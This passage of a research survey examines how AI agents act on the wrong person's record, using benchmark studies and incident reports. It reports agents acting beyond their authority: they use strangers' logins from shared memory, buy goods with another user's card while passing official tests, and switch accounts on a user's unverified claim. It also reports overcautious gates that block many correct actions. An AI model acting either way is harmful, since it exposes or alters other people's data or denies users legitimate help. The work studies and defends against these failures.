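|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches only the customer's invoices | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Searches all invoices with the customer's token | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
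| Searches all invoices with a service account | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% |

The three agents would rank equally on a benchmark. For the third, W is 4%, O is 50% and R is 1. Exposure would reach 5% only if every error showed a customer someone else's invoice.

The error rate per request can also exceed 5%, because benchmarks usually score one mention at a time and a request may contain several. If an agent resolves each reference in "email my last invoice to Alex" correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right about 90% of the time.

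Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors keep affecting the same customers. For example, a company might have 10,000 customers, of whom 500 share a name and postcode with someone whose account comes first in the database. An agent that looks customers up by name and postcode could give these 500 the wrong invoice every time and make no errors for the other 9,500. If all customers ask equally often, its accuracy is 95%.

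Chen and colleagues use a stricter score that would reveal this, in which a shared name counts as a success only if the program gets every question about that name right. For people, their best program found the right page for 67% of questions but passed the stricter test for only 36% of names. With the two Marias, a success would require that each woman ask for her last invoice and get her own.

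## How often do agents act on the wrong record in tests?

In tests with requests that could refer to more than one record, agents act on the wrong one anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending mainly on what the lookup returns and whether the agent may ask which record is meant. These rates help to estimate W, the share of all requests that lead to a wrong record, but they cover only requests written to be confusing. If an agent chose wrongly on a quarter of such requests, and they made up 1% of all requests, W would be 0.25%.

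### The right tool on the wrong record

Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 office tasks involving emails, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Five models (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two of Amazon's Nova models) attempted each task under six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Four of the methods required the model to make a tool call on some record, while the other two let it ask a question instead.

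The methods that required a tool call led to wrong-record actions in 24% to 26% of runs, even though no run used the wrong tool. Narrowing the list of tools barely helped, and giving the model a retrieved list of candidate records didn't help.

The errors came from a few kinds of task. The table shows direct execution, where the model receives only the request, the records and the tools. The numbers of runs are derived from the percentages that Suresh Babu and Indukuri publish.

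| What made the record hard to identify | Runs | Wrong-record actions |
|---|---|---|
| The date or the particular event | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| No unique answer existed | 25 | 25 (100%) |
| A shared name, or the same name in several systems | 65 | 13 (20%) |
| Document versions, similar accounts, near-duplicates, or nothing | 170 | 0 |

13 of the 60 tasks account for 65 of the 78 wrong-record actions, so the overall rate of 26% depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the researchers wrote.

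The five tasks without a unique answer were certain to produce wrong actions, because the model had to act and no record counted as correct. Without those runs, the rate of wrong actions under direct execution falls to 19%.

The eight date tasks are more surprising, because each had an intended answer and all five models missed it every time. They typically chose the right tool but moved an internal launch-sync meeting instead of the launch event. The tasks may have been hard, or the models and the annotators may have read the requests differently. Suresh Babu and Indukuri accept that annotators can disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on.

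The tasks with similar accounts, on which the agents made no errors, contained enough information to identify one account. "Maria Lopez's last invoice" doesn't distinguish between the two Marias unless the agent also has her customer number. Without it, her request belongs with the tasks that have no unique answer.

### A gate with a threshold and a margin

One of the two methods that allowed questions is a confidence gate. The agent gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the words. Call the best score s₁ and the next best s₂. The agent may act only if

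s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ,

where τ is a minimum score and δ is a minimum lead over the runner-up.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.80 and the minimum lead δ is 0.15, both made-up values. An agent searches all invoices for Maria Lopez's last one and scores INV-2055 at 0.90 and INV-2060 at 0.88. The best score passes the threshold, but its lead is only 0.02, so the agent asks. If the agent searches only C-17's invoices, the runner-up might be INV-2041 at 0.40. The lead is then 0.50, so the agent goes ahead. The threshold is still needed because a weak match can have a large lead, as with scores of 0.60 and 0.20.

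The gate can't catch the error if the lookup returns INV-2060 but omits INV-2055. There may then be no close runner-up, so the wrong woman's invoice passes with a score of 0.88.

In the experiment, Suresh Babu and Indukuri prompted the models to compare the candidates. The models did not compute calibrated scores, so the results don't show which values of τ and δ would work well.

With the gate, the models never acted on the wrong record, but they completed only 95 of 300 runs (31.7%) and deferred in the other 205. Deferring was correct in 25 of those runs because the task had no unique answer. In the other 180, the task did have a unique answer, so the models deferred in about two thirds of all runs on such tasks.

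Suresh Babu and Indukuri nevertheless report an "over-clarification" rate of 0%, and conclude that the gate did not add unnecessary friction to clear requests. That rate follows from a narrow definition, which counts a question as unnecessary only if the task is in the category "unambiguous", where a single record plausibly fits. If two people are called Alex, asking which one the user means doesn't count as unnecessary, even when other information settles it.

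Their measure of "safe success" is more informative. It counts a run as a success if the agent acts correctly, or if it asks a question when the task has no unique answer. By this measure the gate scored 40%, against 74% for direct execution. Direct execution got 222 of the 275 answerable runs right and 53 wrong, so some of the gate's extra questions were worth asking. The gate prevented 78 wrong-record actions, but it also prevented at least 127 correct ones. That may be a good trade for deleting customer records, but it probably isn't for showing Maria her own invoice.

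The other method that allowed questions also required the model to record evidence for each match. With this method too, the model never acted on the wrong record, and it completed 26% of runs.

The study lacks a simple comparison with a model that executes requests directly but is allowed to ask the user for clarification. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that different prompts might have made their baselines safer.

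### What agents do when a second record exists

Zhao and colleagues let every agent ask questions and varied what the lookup returned. They wrote 16 requests for irreversible actions, such as cancelling a flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The system prompt described only the agent's role. They tested 36 earlier agents and three newer models, usually running each agent 80 times for each kind of lookup.

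The table shows how often the agents acted. One record fits the request in the top row, and two fit equally well in every other row.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two, from a tool whose description mentions the limit | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
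| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures show how often agents acted without settling which record the user meant, so they are higher than how often agents acted on the wrong record. If the user was equally likely to mean either reservation, an agent that picks one is wrong half the time. The 79% for earlier agents would then correspond to a wrong reservation in about 40% of runs, and the 20% to about 10%.

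The newer models do much better than the earlier agents when something in the search result shows that a second record exists. Otherwise, they act about as often as they would if only one record matched. A better model wouldn't help in that case, because the search returns one reservation whether one or two exist.

A general warning is only a partial solution. When the search included a note that other records might match, the newer models mostly asked for clarification, even when only one record existed. In that case they acted in only 4% to 13% of runs. A company that put the note on every search would have an agent that questions nearly every customer.

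### Knowing about a record and opening it

Oddly, earlier agents acted much more often when given a count of two matches than when given a list of both, though either shows that the name is ambiguous. Most could state the number of matches when Zhao and colleagues asked for it separately. Many mentioned the count in their reasoning and then cancelled the reservation they had been shown.

The agents that stopped had usually opened the second record, which took one more search. Earlier agents acted in 8% of runs where they opened it and 74% of runs where they didn't. This doesn't prove that opening the record made them stop, because a more careful agent may be more likely to do both.

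Within one model, though, opening the second record also went with acting less often. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. At high effort, it opened the record in 95% of runs and acted in 3%. It still acted almost every time at high effort when only one record fit. The three newer models opened the second record in every run where the search count included it.

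Zhao and colleagues also tried instructing agents not to choose for the user when a description fits several records. When the search reported a count of two, the instruction cut how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. But only seven of the 36 agents became selective in the desired way, and 16 acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search listed a single matching record. Like the confidence gate, the instruction made many agents safer by making them act less often. It also did not help agents distinguish one matching record from two when the search returned only the first match.

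### How the wording changes the choice

A user who sounds sure can make an agent more likely to act on an ambiguous request. Zhao and colleagues added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the request, although the search showed two. Among the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on a single match, the added sentence raised how often they acted from 65% to 78%. One agent, GLM-4.7, went from 9% to 95% because it mostly stopped opening the second record. The three newer models still never acted.

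The earlier agents trusted some claims more than others. In another set of tasks, the user asked for an action such as deleting a folder and said the folder was empty, but its record showed one item. Among 27 agents that acted reliably when the claim was true, stating the false claim lowered the rate of acting from 67% to 28%. The agents seem to have checked claims about the record they were about to change, but not claims about whether other records existed.

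Agents also made mistakes when a message combined a clear request with an ambiguous one. When asked to cancel one passenger's reservation and then Sophia Silva's, 29 of the 36 earlier agents acted on the ambiguous request in at least a third of runs, even though the search showed that Silva had two reservations. In 87% of the runs in which they acted on it, they acted on both reservations, and so changed a wrong record as well as the right one.

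Five earlier agents acted in 90% to 99% of runs when asked to email the record's details to a third party, again with both records listed. Presumably they treated sending an email as less serious than cancelling a flight. But if the records belong to different people, the email can be the more harmful mistake, because the agent can't take back what the recipient has read.

### How common are lookups that hide a match?

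Because the lookup affects these results so much, it would help to know what real lookup tools return. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 of them from Model Context Protocol servers, agent-building toolkits, and five agent benchmarks. A Gemini model labeled each tool based on its source code. One of the researchers checked 20 tools and agreed with both main labels on 18.

Many tools limit how many records they return. Of the 211 such tools in the servers and toolkits, 85 (40%) include nothing, such as a count or a link to the next page, to show that more records exist. For 73 of those 85, the underlying service provides this information but the agent's tool discards it. For example, Stripe's service reports `has_more` when a list is incomplete, but a tool for listing Stripe customers drops that field. All 82 limited tools in the benchmarks also omit this information.

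Of the 85 tools without a sign, 79 return at least ten records before they stop, so both Marias would appear in the results. Only four of the 418 tools clearly return just the first match when several records can share a search term. Three of those are in benchmarks, including the name-and-postcode lookup in tau-bench, which hid a second customer and led agents to change the wrong account.

A limit of ten can still affect "my last invoice". If C-17 had forty invoices and the tool returned ten in no useful order, INV-2055 might not be among them. The agent would then choose the newest of the ten, possibly with no indication that the list was incomplete.

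Zhao and colleagues picked the servers and toolkits by hand, so the 40% isn't an estimate for all agents in use. They also counted every tool equally, regardless of how many people use it.

### Acting before checking

An agent may also fail to look up information it has access to. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with an in-car assistant and a language model that plays the driver. In 50 of the tasks, the driver's request is ambiguous. The agent must first try to resolve it from the stored data, and ask the driver only if that fails. Unnecessary questions and wrong actions both count as failures, so an agent as hesitant as the confidence gate would do badly.

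GPT-5 solved 68% of these tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 36% all three times. About 90% of the failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analyzed happened because it acted or asked before gathering enough information. The top model on their later leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 46% all three times. The leaderboard doesn't include any of the latest models.

More recent results show how much the program around the model matters. In *Policy as Code*, Matveev (2026) put fixed rules into ordinary code instead of relying on the model to remember them. With gpt-oss-120b, this program solved 88% of the public ambiguous tasks in all three attempts, compared with the 12% Kirmayr and colleagues had measured for the same model without such a program.

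The improvement is probably smaller on new tasks. Matveev developed the program using the public ones. On a hidden set of 30 tasks of all types, the program solved 60% in all three attempts. It got the same score with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. GPT-5.5 solved more of the hidden tasks at least once (77%, compared with 67%) but was less consistent.

CAR-bench failures often involve a wrong setting rather than a wrong record, so the scores don't measure how often agents act on the wrong record. In one example, the driver asks the agent to open the sunroof without saying how far. The driver's stored preference is 50%, but the agent never checks it and opens the roof completely. The scores are evidence that agents guess when a lookup would have given them the answer, and that they do so inconsistently across attempts.

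### Several plausible records, one correct

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions, in which the right record exists but nothing labels it as the right one. The team generated data for a fictional company and tested six models, each in two agent programs, with three attempts per question.

In one question, a customer received three renewal offers and signed one. The agent must say which offer the customer signed and what price increase it contained. Each offer gives the last day its price is valid, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. In another question, the agent must identify the engineer with the most open items on the company's roadmap. There are two roadmap projects, and the agent has to notice that one stopped changing some time ago.

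The agents made 72 attempts at these two questions and got one right. GPT-5.6 Luna gave that correct answer, on the renewal offer, and answered nothing else correctly in either program. Choosing one of the three offers at random would succeed about a third of the time, so one success in 36 attempts suggests that the agents consistently preferred a wrong offer or didn't find the offers at all. Gruenbaum and colleagues did not keep the answers, so it is impossible to tell which.

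In a third question, two sales systems recorded different amounts for the same deal, and a field in one named the other as the authoritative source. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six attempts, GPT-6 Astra in one of six, and the other four models in none. The strongest model succeeded with this explicit label, but not when it had to infer the answer from dates.

Running code didn't help the models choose the right record. With code, the four strongest models correctly answered 22 to 25 of 27 other questions that stated their rules, so they could search and calculate well enough. On the renewal and roadmap questions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged only 7 to 17 tool calls, compared with 17 to 109 on the rest of the hidden-fact questions, and never declined to answer. They seem to have found a plausible record early and stopped searching.

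These are only a few questions about one invented company, and Gruenbaum and colleagues did not test how well people answer them. They also counted declining to answer as wrong, which is reasonable when an answer exists but gives an agent no credit for caution. The near-zero score shows that current agents can fail badly at this kind of choice, but not how often they face it.

All three renewal offers went to the same customer, so a wrong choice among them would not expose anyone else's data. That would be the same kind of error as showing C-17 her older invoice, INV-2041, when she asked for INV-2055.

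## What happens in tests when another person's record is within reach?

Two experiments tested what agents do when the wrong record belongs to someone else. Zhao and colleagues used a simulated shop where customers shared a name and zip code with other customers. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a memory that also contained other people's logins. In both experiments, agents did the most damage when they had only one candidate and nothing showed that it belonged to someone else.

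### A shop with two Marias

tau-bench, the customer-service test whose name-and-postcode lookup returns only the first match, consists of conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools that read and change a database of customers and orders. A language model plays the customer and follows an instruction about what to ask for, such as cancelling an order.

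Nobody logs in, and the policy lets the agent look up a customer by email address or by name and zip code. This lookup therefore identifies the customer, as the website's login does for C-17. If it returns the wrong account, every later "my" in the conversation also refers to the wrong person.

The test as released can't reveal this kind of mix-up, because no two of its 500 retail customers share both a name and a zip code. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the 87 retail tasks in which the customer can give a zip code but not an email address. For each task, they copied another customer's record and gave the copy the requester's name, city and zip code. The copy kept the other customer's street and had its own email address, orders and payment methods.

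Thirteen agents attempted each task once, for a total of 1,131 conversations in each version of the experiment. The researchers counted two kinds of harm. A wrong-account write is a change to the namesake's records or a charge to the namesake's payment method. A leak is a message that gives the customer a detail from the namesake's profile or orders, such as an order number or email address, that isn't in the customer's own records.

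### Four lookups, one collision

With the released lookup, the result depended on which of the two customers came first in the database. When the namesake came first, agents made wrong-account writes in 23.2% of conversations and leaked data in 92.7%. In most conversations with a wrong-account write, the agent never questioned whose account it had. Agents completed 10% of the tasks, compared with 65% when there was no namesake.

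When the requester came first, there were no wrong-account writes and no leaks. This result follows from the design, in which the lookup never returned the namesake, and isn't evidence that the agents were careful.

Agents leaked data in nearly every conversation but changed it in only a quarter. One likely reason is that the wrong account contained none of the orders the customer was asking about, so the agent often had nothing to cancel or change. Agents could make wrong changes more often when two real customers share a name and have bought similar things.

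The researchers then tried three other lookups:

- A full list returns the account of every customer who matches.
- A masked list does the same but adds a partly hidden street to each account, such as "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street".
- A street check returns an error if two customers match, asks for a street address, and releases an account only when the address fits.

Two thirds of the original instructions contain only a name and a zip code, which aren't enough to tell the two accounts apart. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a customer who also knows their own street and gives it if the agent asks. The table shows those results. The figures for the full and masked lists are averages over the two database orders.

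| Lookup | Wrong-account writes | Leaks | Agent names the namesake's street | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match, no namesake exists | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, namesake first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| First match, requester first | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 65.0% |
| Full list | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Masked list | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

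The full list prevented most wrong-account writes, but agents usually read both profiles to tell the customers apart and then repeated some of what they had read. With the original customer and the namesake first, 192 of the 497 conversations that completed the task also leaked the namesake's data.

The order of records in the database still mattered with a full list. Agents wrote to the wrong account in 86 conversations with the original customer when the namesake's record came first and in 29 when the requester's did.

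In 67 of those 86 conversations, the agent asked the customer about the account before it wrote any data, and the customer's answer usually identified the wrong account. The simulated customer had no email address and often picked one that the agent had just listed. Most real customers know their own email address, so this part of the result may reflect the simulation more than the agents.

With masking, the leak occurred in the agent's question instead. Agents read out both addresses so the requester could choose, which revealed the namesake's street in 63.7% of the conversations where the requester's own records didn't contain it. C-17 already knows her namesake's name and postcode because they are the same as her own, so once she hears the street, she lacks only the house number.

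The street check's zeros for writes and leaks follow from its design, as long as the customer knows the street and tells the truth. The experiment measured whether agents could still do their job, and they completed about as many tasks as when no namesake existed. The customers in the experiment were always honest, but anyone who knows C-42's address could pass the check, so Zhao and colleagues say a real deployment would also need authentication.

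The street check also makes two changes at once. The agent learns which detail to ask for, and it can't see either account until the customer gives that detail. An agent with a full list and an instruction to ask for the street might avoid many of the same wrong-account writes, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

### What the newest models did

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol ran the first 40 tasks. The table shows their results with the customer who knows the street. Where the order affects the result, the namesake comes first.

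| Lookup | Opus 5.5: wrong-account writes | Opus 5.5: completed | GPT-6.1 sol: wrong-account writes | GPT-6.1 sol: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake exists | – | 36 | – | 31 |
| First match | 11 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Full list | 0 | 17 | 0 | 19 |
| Masked list | 0 | 35 | 0 | 26 |
| Street check | 0 | 35 | 0 | 29 |

With the first-match lookup, the newest models did about as badly as the older ones, leaking the namesake's data in 39 and 35 of the 40 conversations. In the researchers' other experiment, these models opened the second record every time a search included it in the count, but here the search gave them no second record to open.

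With the full list, neither model leaked anything or changed the wrong account, though zero in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. But they finished only about half as many tasks as they did without a namesake. With the original customer, they finished just 2 and 9 of 40, mostly because they kept asking for an email address that the customer didn't have.

On the masked list, GPT-6.1 sol named the namesake's street in 31 of 37 eligible conversations and Opus 5.5 in one, so a model can ask which account is right without reading out both streets.

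In the shorter tests without a replying customer, these models stopped and asked nearly every time when the first-match result included a note that other customers might match. The same note helped much less in conversations with the original customer. Wrong-account writes fell only from 11 to 9 of 40 conversations for one model and from 7 to 5 of 40 for the other.

The customer now answered, but the answer often didn't settle which account was the right one. Across the runs with and without the note, the two models wrote to the wrong account 14 times after questioning the account. Ten of those writes followed a reply that fitted both customers. In the other four, the customer told the agent to go ahead with an account that the agent had already called verified.

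Zhao and colleagues also added a sentence to the company policy saying that a name and zip code don't identify a customer if other customers may match. With both the note and this sentence, these two models made no wrong-account writes, but only because they stopped writing to any account. When no namesake existed, the two additions cut the models' completed tasks from 67 to 2 of 80.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. In 87 conversations, gpt-oss-120b unquestioningly wrote to the wrong account 19 times at low reasoning effort and 15 times at high effort.

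### How much depends on the simulated customer?

Testing an agent with simulated customers instead of real ones can change its results considerably. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared the two on tau-bench's successor, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 61% of 483 conversations with people, and in 40% or 70% of conversations with the standard simulated user, depending on which model simulated the user. The mix of failures also changed, including how often conversations got stuck at authentication.

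This makes the 23.2% a rough figure. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on five of the agents with a different model playing the customer, the agents wrote to the wrong account without questioning it in 10% to 15% of conversations. With the original simulated customer, the range across the 13 agents was 13% to 23%. The comparison between lookups is more trustworthy than any single rate, because the full list eliminated these unquestioned writes in the repeat.

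### Other people's logins in a shared memory

Some agents keep notes from earlier sessions and retrieve the relevant ones for each new task. If several people share one memory, the agent can retrieve a note from Alice's session while working for Bob. A study by So and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, which has 99 invented users and simulated versions of apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. The agent does its tasks by writing code that calls the apps.

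The researchers separated three events. The memory search may retrieve another person's login, the agent may use it, and that person's account may change as a result. They call the first event "exposure", but it is less than a cross-user exposure, since only the model has received the login. The chance that an account changes is then

P(changed) = P(retrieved) × P(used, if retrieved) × P(changed, if used).

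The formula holds because an AppWorld agent can get a stranger's login only from memory, and can change the stranger's records only through that login. In 500 runs without memory, no agent acted in anyone else's account. In a system where people can share files or message each other, an agent could affect someone's account without logging in as them, and the formula would miss it.

The memory contained all 763 logins from the users' histories, and the main version of the search gave the agent five notes per task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, those notes included another user's login. This figure ranged from 29% to nearly 100% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes. It fell to zero only when each user had a separate memory.

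Yet agents rarely used what the search had retrieved. DeepSeek Flash used a stranger's login in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they stated facts about "the current user". Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 0 of 30 runs with the second kind of note. However, AppWorld makes it easy to avoid using a stranger's login, because the agent can always fetch the requester's own password from another tool.

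### When the only login is a stranger's

To find out what would make agents use another user's login, So and colleagues built a stress test. They took a memory containing the requester's own logins and replaced one with another user's working login for the same app. A heading described the logins as records from "my previous sessions" that the agent could use directly. The only sign that one belonged to someone else was a username that didn't fit the requester's name.

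This misled all seven models in 80% to 94% of runs. Each model changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of its 35 runs. These rates don't estimate how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the set-up for its danger and an agent that uses a login under such a heading is arguably just following instructions.

They then varied the wording and left the login itself alone. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the stranger's login.

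| How memory presents the login | DeepSeek Flash | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the user's record, no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Same, with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Same, plus a warning that some sessions were for others | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| As a note on an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
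| As a note that begins with the owner's name | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the note includes a name. "Earlier session: logged into Gmail" becomes "Earlier session for Norman Smith: logged into Gmail", followed by the same username and password. Adding the name cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1, counting an earlier set of tasks for two of the models. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 account for only one of the 92, because they mostly ignored the notes even without a name. The evidence that names help therefore comes from the other four models.

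Owners' names worked equally well on 35 tasks where the usernames were phone numbers, which suggests that agents were not simply comparing the name with a similar username. On those tasks, DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 each used the stranger's login in 17 runs without the owner's name and in none with it. The agent also needs to be told whom it is working for. When the researchers removed the line that introduces the requester, agents used logins despite the owner's name in 9 of 95 runs.

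The position of the owner's name also seems to have mattered. With an owner field at the start of the record, misuse occurred in 4 runs for DeepSeek Flash and 3 for Sonnet 5, compared with 23 and 28 when the name came at the end. The two versions also differed in punctuation, so position may not fully explain the difference. A general instruction to use only the requester's own logins was less effective than the owner field at the start, with misuse in 13 and 25 runs.

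The names in a memory are only as reliable as the process that writes them. When the researchers deliberately put the requester's name on the stranger's login, agents used it in 13 and 19 of 35 runs when it was stored as a note, and in 32 and 30 when it was stored as a record with the owner first. A faulty merge of the two Marias' accounts would mislabel INV-2060 in the same way.

For the two Marias, the notes would need to give a customer number instead of the name they share.

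Naming the owner slightly reduced task completion. When memory held only the requester's own logins, agents with owner-named notes completed 3 to 5 fewer of 35 tasks than agents with no memory. Many of the agents with notes looked up the password again anyway.

### Passing the test with somebody else's card

In one run, Andrew Brown asked for a pair of Samsung earbuds. DeepSeek Flash found an Amazon login in memory, tagged as Katie Simpson's, and used it. It ordered the earbuds for $230 with her saved card and had them sent to her address. The run passed all nine of AppWorld's official tests.

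So and colleagues found 29 runs that passed the official check while using another user's access. In 19 of the 28 runs with detailed records, the agent had changed the other person's account. A team that looked only at the success rate would have counted these runs as successes.

Counting changed accounts also misses harm. When agents logged in to a stranger's Gmail, they mostly only read the mail, which leaves no change for an audit to find. In an earlier set of tasks, agents also seldom checked whose account they were in after logging in to someone else's. DeepSeek Flash opened the account's profile in 12 of 98 such runs, and Sonnet 5 did so in 5 of 116.

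### Skipping the identity check, or switching identity

An agent can also get the right result without establishing who is asking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a caller to an airline offers a booking reference, and the agent changes the booking without the identity check that the policy requires. The caller happens to be the right person, so nothing goes wrong. But a booking reference doesn't show who is calling, and the next caller may have guessed it.

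To catch violations of this kind, the researchers had a language model read whole conversations from 26 of tau-bench's airline tasks. It checked whether 15 models followed four rules, including one on identity verification. The most recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model. Skipped identity checks therefore seem to be the smaller problem in these tasks, as far as the language model's judgments can be trusted.

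Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times and found that agents tended to take similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. This finding covers all actions, not identity checks in particular, but it is still a reason for caution, because an identity check can't protect a customer's booking if the agent has already read it out.

An agent can also start with the right identity and then switch because the user tells it to. So and colleagues added a sentence to ten tasks in which the user claimed to be authorized to manage a named person's Gmail account and asked the agent to work there. That person's login was in memory, along with the owner's name. DeepSeek Flash acted in the named account in 9 of 10 runs, and Sonnet 5 did so in 8 of 10. Without the added sentence, neither model did so in any run.

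The agents had only the user's word, though they weren't necessarily wrong to believe it, since people do manage each other's accounts. C-17 could try the same sentence to get C-42's invoices from a support agent that uses a service account. In the tests, the owner's name made the switch easier because it told the agent which login to use.

### What makes a retrieved record harmful?

In the shared-memory experiment, agents misused a stranger's login much less often when they also saw other logins for the same app. When So and colleagues put the requester's own login next to the stranger's in the stress test, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek Flash and to none for Sonnet 5. Misuse was also lower with three strangers' logins than with one, at 10 runs for DeepSeek Flash and 3 for Sonnet 5. Presumably, several logins for the same app make it clear that they can't all belong to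 the requester.

The same pattern appeared when the memory search chose the notes. If the notes were worded as the user's own records, DeepSeek Flash used a stranger's login in 8 of 60 runs with the top five notes and in 34 to 36 with only the top note. A developer who shortens the list to keep the agent focused could therefore make it less safe, as tau-bench's first-match lookup does.

A separate identity check also helps, if it can tell the people apart. So and colleagues tested an agent with shared memory in tau-bench's retail shop, and other customers' records reached the agent in 86 of 115 tasks. It accessed another customer's account in one task, the same as without the memory, probably because the shop's policy required it to identify the customer before acting, whatever the memory contained. Zhao and colleagues used the same shop, but their agent wrote to the wrong account in a quarter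 of conversations because the customer they added passed the same identity check.

The kind of data also matters. A stranger's login does no harm until the agent uses it, so the agent can still ignore it or fetch the right one. But an agent that mistakes a stranger's invoice for the requester's leaks it just by answering the request, which would explain why leaks were so much more common than wrong-account writes in the shop.

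In Maria's case, a lookup that returns both INV-2055 and INV-2060 could be harmless if each row includes a customer number and the agent has hers, C-17. If it returns only INV-2060, under the name Maria Lopez, she will probably see her namesake's bill.

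## What do incident reports from shared services show?

In the tests, researchers deliberately put another person's record within the agent's reach. Companies that keep many customers' records in one system face the same risk every day, and a few have had to explain publicly how their software linked people to the wrong account or data. The table compares the five cases with enough documentation. The first two involve tools built for AI. Ordinary code was at fault in the other three, although one involved ChatGPT and the ServiceNow flaw gave access to AI agents.

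| Case | What the software matched wrongly, or could have | Component responsible | Attacker | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, April–May 2026 | A stranger's email address to somebody's account | Account-recovery code | Yes | Up to 20,225 people |
| Asana, May–June 2025 | One organization's data to a user in another | Server for AI assistants | No | About 1,000 customers |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | One user's data to another user's request | Cache software | No | Payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window |
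| Wyze cameras, February 2024 | One household's camera to another's account | Cache software | No | About 13,000 people received strangers' images |
| ServiceNow, fixed October 2025 | An email address, without proof, to an employee's account | Account-linking code | None known | No known victims |

### Instagram's reset links

*Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. People locked out of Instagram could ask its recovery tool to email them a password-reset link. The link should go only to an address already on the account, but for about six weeks the system also sent links to addresses that had never been on it. An outsider could then reset the password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

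Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes this to "a bug in a separate code path". The code did not properly compare the address the person supplied with the one on the account. Meta wrote that the AI-assisted tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended".

Press accounts describe the assistant as central to the attack. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video, released by the attackers, in which the assistant linked a new email address to someone else's account on request and sent a one-time code to that address. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* also describes hackers tricking the chatbot. Meta did not respond to Krebs on Security's questions about the video.

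Both versions could be true, since the assistant may have accepted a stranger's address and passed it to code that failed to check it. In its letter, Meta does not describe what the assistant did, so outsiders can't tell how much the model decided. The tool helped strangers take over accounts, so "worked properly" is a generous description. But a working check would have rejected the address whatever the model did, and Meta promises to repair that check before it relaunches the tool.

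The attackers named the account they wanted, and the system found the right account but wrongly treated it as theirs. Maria's login establishes that "my" means C-17, but a person who is locked out can't log in, so the system has to use the address on file to establish whose account it is. Instead, it relied on an address the requester supplied. It became a confused deputy, using its own power over accounts on behalf of someone who had no such power.

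The entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. In Nebraska, Meta counted 37 people who had no two-factor authentication, whose password the tool had reset, and whose account an unauthorized party had probably entered. Meta called 37 an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the owners. SecurityWeek also treats the total as an upper bound, so *this week in security* was wrong to write "at least 20,225". The count excludes people whose password the attackers reset but whose account was protected by two-factor authentication.

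According to the Maine entry, the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Krebs on Security reported that word of the method began to spread on Telegram that same day. Meta has not explained why it didn't notice the breach earlier, and said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed. The Maine entry doesn't make clear whether the total includes people outside the United States.

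### Asana's server for AI assistants

Asana makes project-management software. Each organization that uses it is a tenant, meaning one of many customers sharing the same software and database. On 1 May 2025 Asana released a Model Context Protocol server that let assistants such as ChatGPT work with a user's projects and tasks. On 4 June it found a bug and took the server offline.

In a notice to customers quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana wrote that the bug could have exposed an organization's information to other users of the server, and that no hack or malicious activity had caused it. In a later quarterly report, Asana told investors about "a flaw in the implementation of our Model Context Protocol feature".

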